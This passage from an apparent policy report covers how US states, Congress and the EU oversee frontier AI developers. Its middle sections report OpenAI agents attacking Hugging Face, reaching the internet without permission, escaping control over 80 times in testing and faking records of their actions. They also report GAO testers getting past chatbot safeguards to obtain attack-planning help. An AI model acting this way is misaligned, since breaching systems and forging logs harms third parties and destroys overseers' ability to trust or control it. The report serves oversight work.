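A federal rule could also reduce what state legislators learn. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident rules if that standard is at least substantially equivalent, even if it doesn't require any report to California. New York and Illinois have similar arrangements. If developers switched to reporting only to the federal government, California's annual summary could be nearly empty, since it covers the incidents the state has reviewed. If the federal standard later fell short, California would have to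 withdraw its acceptance. Developers would then have to report to the state again, but only after a gap in reporting.

### Who should read the reports

California's Legislature wrote in SB 53 itself that it was keeping reports secret because they may contain information that could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". For example, a report on a break-in may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Confidentiality probably also makes reports more candid, because engineers who expect competitors and opposing lawyers to read their account will leave things out.

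These are good reasons to keep a fresh report from the public, but weaker reasons to keep it from every legislator. In the same law, the Legislature said it wanted to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy. Legislators write much of that policy, but an anonymised annual summary gives them little evidence.

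Leaving the choice to officials also creates a conflict of interest, because the Office of Emergency Services is under the governor's control. If a report showed that the office reacted slowly, or that a law the governor championed was too narrow, his own officials would decide whether legislators saw it.

Congress's intelligence committees receive secret briefings on covert operations. A state could adopt a similar model of limited access by requiring officials to give full incident reports to the chair and senior minority member of one committee within a few days. Each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak, but two legislators would add little to the number of officials and company staff who already know.

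The larger drawback is that a legislator who learns something in confidence can't use it in a public hearing or explain to colleagues why the law needs changing. The state could limit this problem by setting a publication date, such as 90 days after the report, and extending it only while the flaw remains unfixed.

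## How can legislators investigate what firms and agencies keep secret?

A congressional committee can order a company or an official to testify and hand over documents, and a company has few legal grounds to refuse. But enforcing the order can take most of a year against a company and longer against the executive branch, while developers release new models every few months. In 2026 OpenAI answered legislators' letters mostly by pointing to material it had already published. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to a public hearing on 17 December after senators from his own party threatened to subpoena him.

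### From a letter to a court order

Any member can write a letter, but nobody has to answer it, as four House members found when they wrote to Lutnick about Fable 5 in June. A committee's letter carries more weight, partly because lying to a committee in an authorised investigation is a crime even when not under oath. The majority party controls most of the stronger investigative powers.

| Tool | Who can use it | If the target refuses |
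|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing happens unless a committee takes it up |
| Hearing or private interview | A committee, usually at the chair's decision | The committee can issue a subpoena |
| Subpoena | Most House chairs alone; in the Senate, usually the chair with the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote | The full chamber can vote for contempt or a lawsuit |
| Closed briefing | Members whom the executive or company agrees to brief | A committee can press through spending bills, and the Senate through nominations |
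| Audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Committees and their leaders, including the minority's | GAO can sue an agency, but has no general right to a private firm's records |

Contempt is a formal finding that someone has obstructed Congress. The chamber can refer the case to the Justice Department, and a conviction can bring up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, defied a House committee in October 2021 and entered prison in July 2024, 18 months after the committee ended without getting his testimony. Prosecutors can also decline a case, and the president can pardon the witness, so the threat is weak against anyone the president wants to protect.

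A lawsuit is better suited to getting documents. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified-advertising website. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, but a judge did not order him to comply until August 2016, ten months after the subpoena.

A minority of senators can filibuster a vote to enforce a subpoena in court. HuffPost's *Senate Judiciary Committee Approves Subpoenas In Supreme Court Ethics Probe* reported that in 2023 the committee authorised subpoenas to two private citizens with 11 Democratic votes after the Republicans walked out. Enforcing them would have taken 60 votes, according to *Senate committee authorizes subpoenas of Harlan Crow and Leonard Leo* (2023), from the left-wing site Daily Kos. So even from January, Democrats would need some Republican votes to take an AI company to court. The House can sue by simple majority, which makes a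 House chair's threat more credible.

Each chamber also has the power to arrest a defiant witness itself, but neither has used it since the 1930s.

### Grounds for refusing

Executive privilege is the president's claim that he may keep certain communications within the executive branch confidential. It hinders congressional investigations largely by delaying them. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 but didn't question him until June 2021, after Trump had left office. The Justice Department doesn't prosecute officials for withholding information over which the president has claimed privilege. The law that lets the Senate sue for compliance with its subpoenas excludes officials who assert a governmental privilege with the executive's authorisation.

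A company can't claim the president's privilege, but the executive may try to stop it from answering Congress. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the government's requests for national security wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to rule for either branch and told them to negotiate. The same could happen if a committee asked Anthropic or OpenAI for its correspondence with the National Security Agency about a model.

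Classification restricts who can see a document and what they can do with it. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, but their staff do. In practice, the executive decides which members see the most sensitive material.

Trade secrets give a company much less protection. Congress doesn't recognise them as a reason to ignore a subpoena, and under *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) a company generally can't sue a committee to block one. Companies usually bargain instead, offering documents in return for a promise not to publish them. A committee that wants an answer quickly has reason to accept.

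### What OpenAI handed over

On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a House letter asking OpenAI for the logs of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Casar (2026) also called for hearings and a full investigation, but his party was in the minority and could not order them. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

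In its reply, OpenAI admitted mistakes, including poor isolation of the test environment, but otherwise pointed to material already public. Casar wrote back on 2 September that the logs were still missing and listed nine other gaps. OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, how it had classified them under its own safety framework, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident.

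Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened a formal investigation on 9 September. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions and a request for documents, due by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had continued its tests after it saw the agents misbehaving. He also asked for every case since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. The same day, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

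OpenAI responded publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Axios reported that Hawley had already read that report and complained that OpenAI "redacted many important details". Outside reviewers could not fill the gaps. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his objection that these reviewers had no way to query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity.

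Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, a day before his deadline. Chris Painter, president of METR, the non-profit that led the outside review, asked for more public disclosure. Hawley argued that developers should be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). It isn't clear what documents OpenAI gave Hawley. He will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January, so others will have to decide whether to pursue the documents.

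California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), his complaint says the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI thus gave a law enforcement official a figure close to the count Casar had wanted, which it had left out of its reply to him. The subpoena may not have produced the number, however, and the 80 cases are not 80 separate cyberattacks.

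### Three days of questions for Nvidia

Congress learned more from Nvidia. In December 2025, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, while the excluded Democrats asked for public testimony (Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025)). A year later, after Huang had resigned and been reinstated, both parties questioned him.

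Leaders of two House committees interviewed Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. They asked how Nvidia's chips had reached China and what he knew about Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Jensen Huang's most frequent answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". The next day Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the same committees that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China. Jensen Huang hadn't mentioned this, according to Gregory Meeks, the Foreign Affairs Committee's senior Democrat, quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

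On 3 December, at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing, Huang confirmed the request (WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*). Questioning two witnesses separately had given the senators a specific point to ask about, which made it harder to answer "I do not recall".

Huang also acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025 after some of its employees resisted an inspection, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. But he maintained that he had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

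The senators learned less about the government's part. Huang described two calls from Trump after his resignation and denied that the president had expected anything in return for his reinstatement, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. He had told the House about disappearing messages with Trump, so a subpoena may recover little. He can't explain why the Commerce Department approved particular chip sales, because only its officials know.

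On 1 December Senate Republicans said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had refused to appear at a hearing planned for 10 December. Semafor reported that the White House had told him not to go, which the White House denied (Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*). The Senate Banking Committee then announced a closed session, and on 2 December he agreed to a public one. Thom Tillis, a Republican, still had the committee authorise a subpoena, by voice vote, in case he didn't come (CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*). The courts might not have enforced it for a year or more. The pressure it put on him was probably political, since a cabinet secretary who defied both parties would have looked as if he had something to hide.

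### Inquiries promised for January

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what legislators say they will investigate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, has promised a wide-ranging inquiry into Nvidia and into "corrupt abuse of power" by Lutnick and his department. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are already looking into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

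On 24 November the senior Democrats on four House committees asked Trump what he had known about Huang's relationship, and when. They also asked for the White House's communications with Nvidia's board between Huang's resignation and his return, and requested a response by 8 December. If Trump refuses, in January they can subpoena the board for its records of those communications.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, intends to find out how buyers evaded the export controls. The committee's Republican chairman had kept the committee out of the interviews on 1 and 2 December, but it has asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December. In the Senate, Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Homeland Security Committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to critical infrastructure.

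So far these plans have produced letters and public commitments, most of which concern chips and the conduct of officials. A committee that wanted to know how OpenAI or Anthropic decides to release a model would have to ask for other documents, such as draft risk assessments and safety committee minutes.

### One AI committee or many

The banking, foreign affairs and intelligence committees have all dealt with chips, and AI as a whole concerns many more committees. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, therefore proposed a select committee on AI, a special panel that one chamber sets up for a particular subject. Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján had made similar requests in September. Luján wrote that his version would "complement, not displace" existing committees (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

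Chris Van Hollen of Maryland prefers a joint House-Senate committee. He lost the Democrats' leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer hasn't taken a position.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wants to see the details first. In the House, Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel as recently as October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Democrats had not decided as of 4 December, according to the Associated Press.

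The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their jurisdiction, but they also have a point. The Commerce Committee already has staff who know the department that issues export letters, while a new panel would spend months hiring. A select committee that can only hold hearings also has to hand its conclusions to the chairs who opposed it. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that earlier working groups and new committees failed to advance bills beyond basic proposals and road maps.

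Schumer, who led one of those efforts, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" in 2023, at which senators heard from technology executives without press or public present. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy helped to defeat the legislation, because nobody outside the forums understood the proposals or why they were urgent. Republican opposition surely mattered too. But the Nvidia inquiry suggests that private sessions can be useful when sworn public testimony soon follows.

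Some House members have formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus without waiting for their leaders. It has more than two dozen members and is led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, and to inform Congress's response. A caucus has no subpoena power and no staff of its own, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to tell it.

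### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has once before created a committee for a single dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear materials and weapons production under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so members didn't have to know what to ask for. A 1954 law extended this duty to the Defense Department's work on atomic energy.

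Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy served for many years and had a staff cleared to read secret documents. The committee also had legislative power. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and it handled nearly all legislation on atomic energy, so the Atomic Energy Commission could not play a House committee off against a Senate one. Certain decisions, such as agreements to share nuclear technology with another country, could not take effect until they had been before the committee for 30 days.

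The commission still withheld some information. In 1956 its safety advisers doubted there was enough information to show that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission allowed construction anyway, and would give the committee the advisers' report only if it stayed confidential. Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, objected publicly. In 1957 Congress required the advisers' reports on reactor licences to be made public.

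Over time the joint committee came to promote the industry it oversaw. Its members had built careers on nuclear power, and critics who worried about reactor safety or radiation had no rival committee to turn to. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated reactors. Several of the joint committee's leading members retired or lost their seats, and other committees wanted its work. The House took away the joint committee's power over bills in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year.

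An AI committee with the same legal rights would know less. In 1946 the government owned the nuclear materials and the factories, so the commission knew almost everything worth knowing. Today the companies know the most about their models, and a duty on agencies to inform the committee would cover only what developers had told those agencies. Even so, the committee would receive the results of pre-release tests and the text of the White House's unpublished framework without having to ask. Either chamber can set up a committee by itself, but a binding duty to inform it would require a law, and therefore Trump's signature or a veto override.

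### Telling eight members

Intelligence law uses the same phrase, "fully and currently informed", but lets the president limit which members of Congress are told. Before the United States secretly tries to influence events abroad, the president must approve the covert action in a written "finding" and normally report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

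They can question officials and object in private, and sometimes a president changes his plans. They can't veto the operation, because the law doesn't require the committees' approval. Congress can cut off the money, as it did in the 1980s for the rebels in Nicaragua, but eight people can't do that without telling the rest of Congress what the money is for.

Legislators who receive restricted briefings also can't easily get advice. In July 2003, after such a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not fully evaluate the programme because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy, and the programme continued.

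Notice also depends on the president's willingness to give it. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Congress learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. It tightened the law in 1991, but a president can still withhold advance notice as long as he later gives his reasons "in a timely fashion".

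The ban on outside advice would hinder legislators even more when they oversee an AI system. A senator can form a view on arming rebels without a technical adviser, but few could judge alone whether a jailbreak justifies shutting down a model. The FRONTIER Act's plan to send emergency orders to whole committees would work better, provided cleared staff could also read them.

### Who can read the documents

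Even if OpenAI had given Casar every log he wanted, a congressional office with one technology adviser would have struggled to find the important pages, let alone notice forged ones. OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked records of what the agents had done. Three specialists spent six days on the material at OpenAI and covered only part of the incident.

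Congress used to have more help assessing technology. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose board had six members from each chamber, split evenly between the parties. The office had about 140 permanent staff, and its reports explained what a technology could do and what each policy option would involve. Critics said it was slow and duplicated the work of other bodies. In 1995 it was closed by a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink government, beginning with Congress.

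Several bodies now share its work. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings, fellowship programmes place scientists and engineers in members' offices, and GAO has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019.

GAO can also investigate directly. At Hassan's request, its investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They sought help planning an attack with explosives from two of the systems and an attack on the electrical grid from two. They got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each system within 12 hours. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare the companies.

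The investigators needed no subpoena because they used products that anyone can use. For the same reason, investigators can't use this method to test a model that a developer keeps inside the company. The report is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November, months after the tests. By then, developers may already have released successors to some of the models.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The money would normally come from the annual bill that funds Congress.

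## What can state legislatures decide when Congress has not acted?

State legislatures can require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors. Laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois contain the main binding duties on frontier developers in the United States. A state could probably also forbid developers to release a dangerous model to its residents. California's legislature voted for such a ban in 2024 and New York's did in 2025, but both governors kept the ban from becoming law. President Trump has tried since December 2025 to remove state AI laws without an act of Congress, but all three frontier laws were still on the books as of 4 December 2026.

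### The order of December 2025

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by saying so in a statute. A state law is also preempted when a company can't obey both it and a federal law. A federal agency's rules can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject, but the president can't preempt state law by order. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts Trump's approach to AI with airline deregulation, where Congress itself barred the states from regulating fares and routes.

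Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It calls for one national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones", and gives federal officials several tasks in the meantime.

| Part of the order | What officials must do | Can it displace a state law? |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | Sue states over their AI laws | Only if a court rules against the state |
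| Commerce Department list | Name "onerous" state laws | No |
| Funding conditions | Deny some federal money to states with such laws | No, but a state may drop a law to keep the money |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | Only if Congress has given the FCC power over AI models |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | No, though a court could adopt the argument |
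| Proposed federal law | Draft a preemption statute for Congress | Yes, if Congress passes it |

The FTC's part relies on the unusual theory that when a state requires a developer to adjust a model's truthful answers to reduce bias, it forces the developer to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. Commentators call the theory untested, according to Mondaq's *March 2026*. It would be of little use against California's SB 53, which doesn't specify what models must output.

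The order bars Trump's advisers from proposing that Congress override state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, or the state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to proposals to Congress, so they don't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law. They don't mention laws on catastrophic risk.

Commerce had until 11 March 2026 to publish its list. It had not done so when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, some time after 24 April. The delay also postponed the FCC's deadline, which runs from the list's publication.

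### Colorado changes its law

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the litigation task force on 9 January. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The motion appeared to be the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

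The Colorado law required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. It was not about frontier models. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent even unintentional differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. xAI also argued that Colorado was forcing it to change what its Grok model says and was regulating business far outside the state's borders, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

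The legislature replaced the law before a judge had decided any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement at both sides' request, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The legislature then passed the replacement by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and instead requires companies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026).

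The administration can count that as a win, but the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that Colorado had already begun. The state had postponed the law twice, and a working group that Polis set up had spent months rewriting it. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the Colorado law in July, two months after its repeal.

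In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people. The department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's opinion (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

The equal protection argument from Colorado would not work against the three frontier laws, because they don't require developers to treat any group differently, so the Justice Department would need another theory. The order suggests interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, California can probably set conditions on a model that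 a San Francisco company offers to Californians.

A free speech challenge is a more serious threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions about risk. California would answer that safety tests are facts about a product, which governments have long made manufacturers disclose. That answer seems right for test results but less certain for a developer's views on which risks are acceptable.

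### Broadband money and a one-page memo

The administration has had more success with pressure than with lawsuits. It applies that pressure mainly through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. About $21 billion of the programme's $42.45 billion is left over after the planned construction, and the order denies that money to states with "onerous" AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

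The last phrase may nullify the rest. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but an agency can generally enforce only those that Congress authorised, and Congress did not mention AI laws when it set up the programme. Senior House Democrats called the plan "blatantly unlawful" in a March letter, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). They described it as impoundment, the refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated.

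A state that wants to test this in court needs a decision to challenge, and the administration has been slow to make one. The agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, missed its March deadline. A September notice covered a new round of construction but did not name any state that would lose money (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were still asking for guidance on the other uses of the money on 30 September.

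Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that some Missouri legislators, with $900 million at stake, hesitated over a bill to ensure that a person or company is always liable for harm caused by AI. It also reports that Louisiana representatives dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House was opposed. The agency said it would target only a "handful" of state laws, but without a list, every legislature had to guess whether its own laws were included.

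The White House can sometimes stop a state AI bill just by objecting to it, as happened in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a frontier AI law much like California's, with published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February the White House sent a one-page memo that called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026). Fiefia withdrew the bill later in the year and plans to bring it back next session. He has said he supports a national framework but that it "should come through Congress".

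Congress could cut off this pressure by withholding funds. Six days after the order, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to bar the use of federal funds to carry it out, and he also offered the bill as an amendment to a spending package, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Trump would probably veto a separate bill. The ban would have a better chance from January as part of an annual spending act, which he needs.

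### What Congress has voted on

Trump issued the order after Congress had declined to do what he wanted. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of his tax and spending bill. The House gave the moratorium little thought. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the moratorium.

The Senate rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to accept it to receive new broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the whole provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it. Still, senators had considered and dropped this condition on broadband money five months before Trump ordered something similar.

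Supporters of preemption tried again to add it to the defence bill that December, but negotiators left it out. Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation* describes both decisions as bipartisan and reports that 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in 2025. Congress's refusal to preempt makes it harder for the president's lawyers to claim that Congress has already authorised his actions, though it doesn't forbid him to sue states or argue with them.

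In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a narrower version in the discussion draft that preceded their FRONTIER Act. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

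Release decisions would have been hard to classify as either development or deployment. A state that forbids a company to launch a model until the company fixes a flaw is regulating deployment, but the company has to change how it develops the model to comply. A court would have had to decide which category applied, and three years of such litigation might have been as effective as a clear ban.

Trahan's November revision would reportedly override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rule. States could then go further by adding an audit or even a ban on dangerous releases, whereas the June draft would have barred states for three years from exceeding the federal rule. Courts would still have to decide what "weaker" means. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were shorter than California's but applied to fewer kinds of incident, it isn't obvious whether California's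 rule would survive.

### One national rule or several

The usual complaint about state laws is the cost of complying with 50 different sets of them, especially for start-ups. At the same event on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the technology lobbyist who questioned what an AI audit would measure, said that some states, for example, require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do so. He said small firms may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult, as Keith reported.

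This argument is good for AI law in general but weak for frontier law. Only three states have frontier statutes, the statutes are similar, and California's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, which can afford to file separate incident reports in three states.

A better argument for a national rule is that a developer normally releases the same model across the country, so the strictest state can end up setting the terms for everyone. State officials also lack the classified information that federal agencies use to judge a cyber or biological threat. A Texan who wants the model released sooner, or wants it stopped, can't vote for California's legislators. But Texans do have representatives in Congress, which can override California's rules whenever it can agree on a replacement.

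Speaking at the same event as Schruers, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy". The frontier laws partly support that description. California passed its law without an audit requirement, New York then set a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. Congress can compare the results before it decides. The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank usually wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

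Fiefia wants states to keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objects to removing state rules before an adequate federal one exists, and told the audience that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Many state officials would also welcome a federal law. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

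A floor resolves most of the objections on both sides, except the complaint that the strictest state decides for everyone. For catastrophic risk, that drawback seems acceptable for now. A ceiling would leave enforcement largely to a Commerce Secretary whom the president can dismiss, and if the Secretary did nothing, no state could impose a stricter rule.

### Governors against their own legislatures

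Governors also constrain state legislatures. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes legislators returning with narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones as too hard on the industry. For frontier models, the governors' changes removed the one provision that would have given a legislature a direct say over release.

California's SB 1047 passed both chambers in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have judged the risk first, but the attorney general could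 have sued them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost, so it might give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Those are fair criticisms of a compute threshold. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure, so the threshold can't have been a decisive objection. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's ban on dangerous releases and its shutdown requirement.

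Legislators could have overridden the veto of SB 1047 with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. That would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received fewer than 50. California's legislature has not overridden a veto since around 1980.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul got a similar result without a veto. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it in the next session, and Hochul signed the Act on those terms in December. The amended Act no longer has the prohibition, and its maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul also had the law create an office to oversee developers within the Department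 of Financial Services, which she controls. Legislators kept the shorter deadline for incident reports.

A governor gains an advantage by negotiating after the legislature has voted, because legislators must accept her changes or risk losing the whole bill. The public also sees less of this bargaining than of a committee debate. Hochul could reply that a law close to California's spares developers a second set of rules, which is what critics of a patchwork of state laws say they want.

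In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI systems. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a proposal to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models, and to give developers of certified models some protection from injury lawsuits. As first drafted, both proposals addressed the shortage of auditors that people had reason to trust, and neither would have let the state stop a release.

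State attorneys general can act without a new bill or the governor's signature. On 14 October, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts under existing laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). State legislators passed such laws long before chatbots existed, and a federal ban on laws "specifically regulating" AI development would probably leave them in force.

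## What say does the European Parliament keep under the AI Act?

The European Parliament can veto some changes to the EU's rules on AI models, including changes to the computing threshold that triggers the heaviest duties. It has no vote on whether a developer may release a particular model or must withdraw it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had power to act against models since 2 August 2026. As of 4 December, it had sent developers questions but had announced no fines or orders against models.

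### Two lawmakers and one enforcer

The Commission proposed the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. The Parliament, whose 720 members are directly elected, and the Council, where national governments vote, then had to agree on the text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

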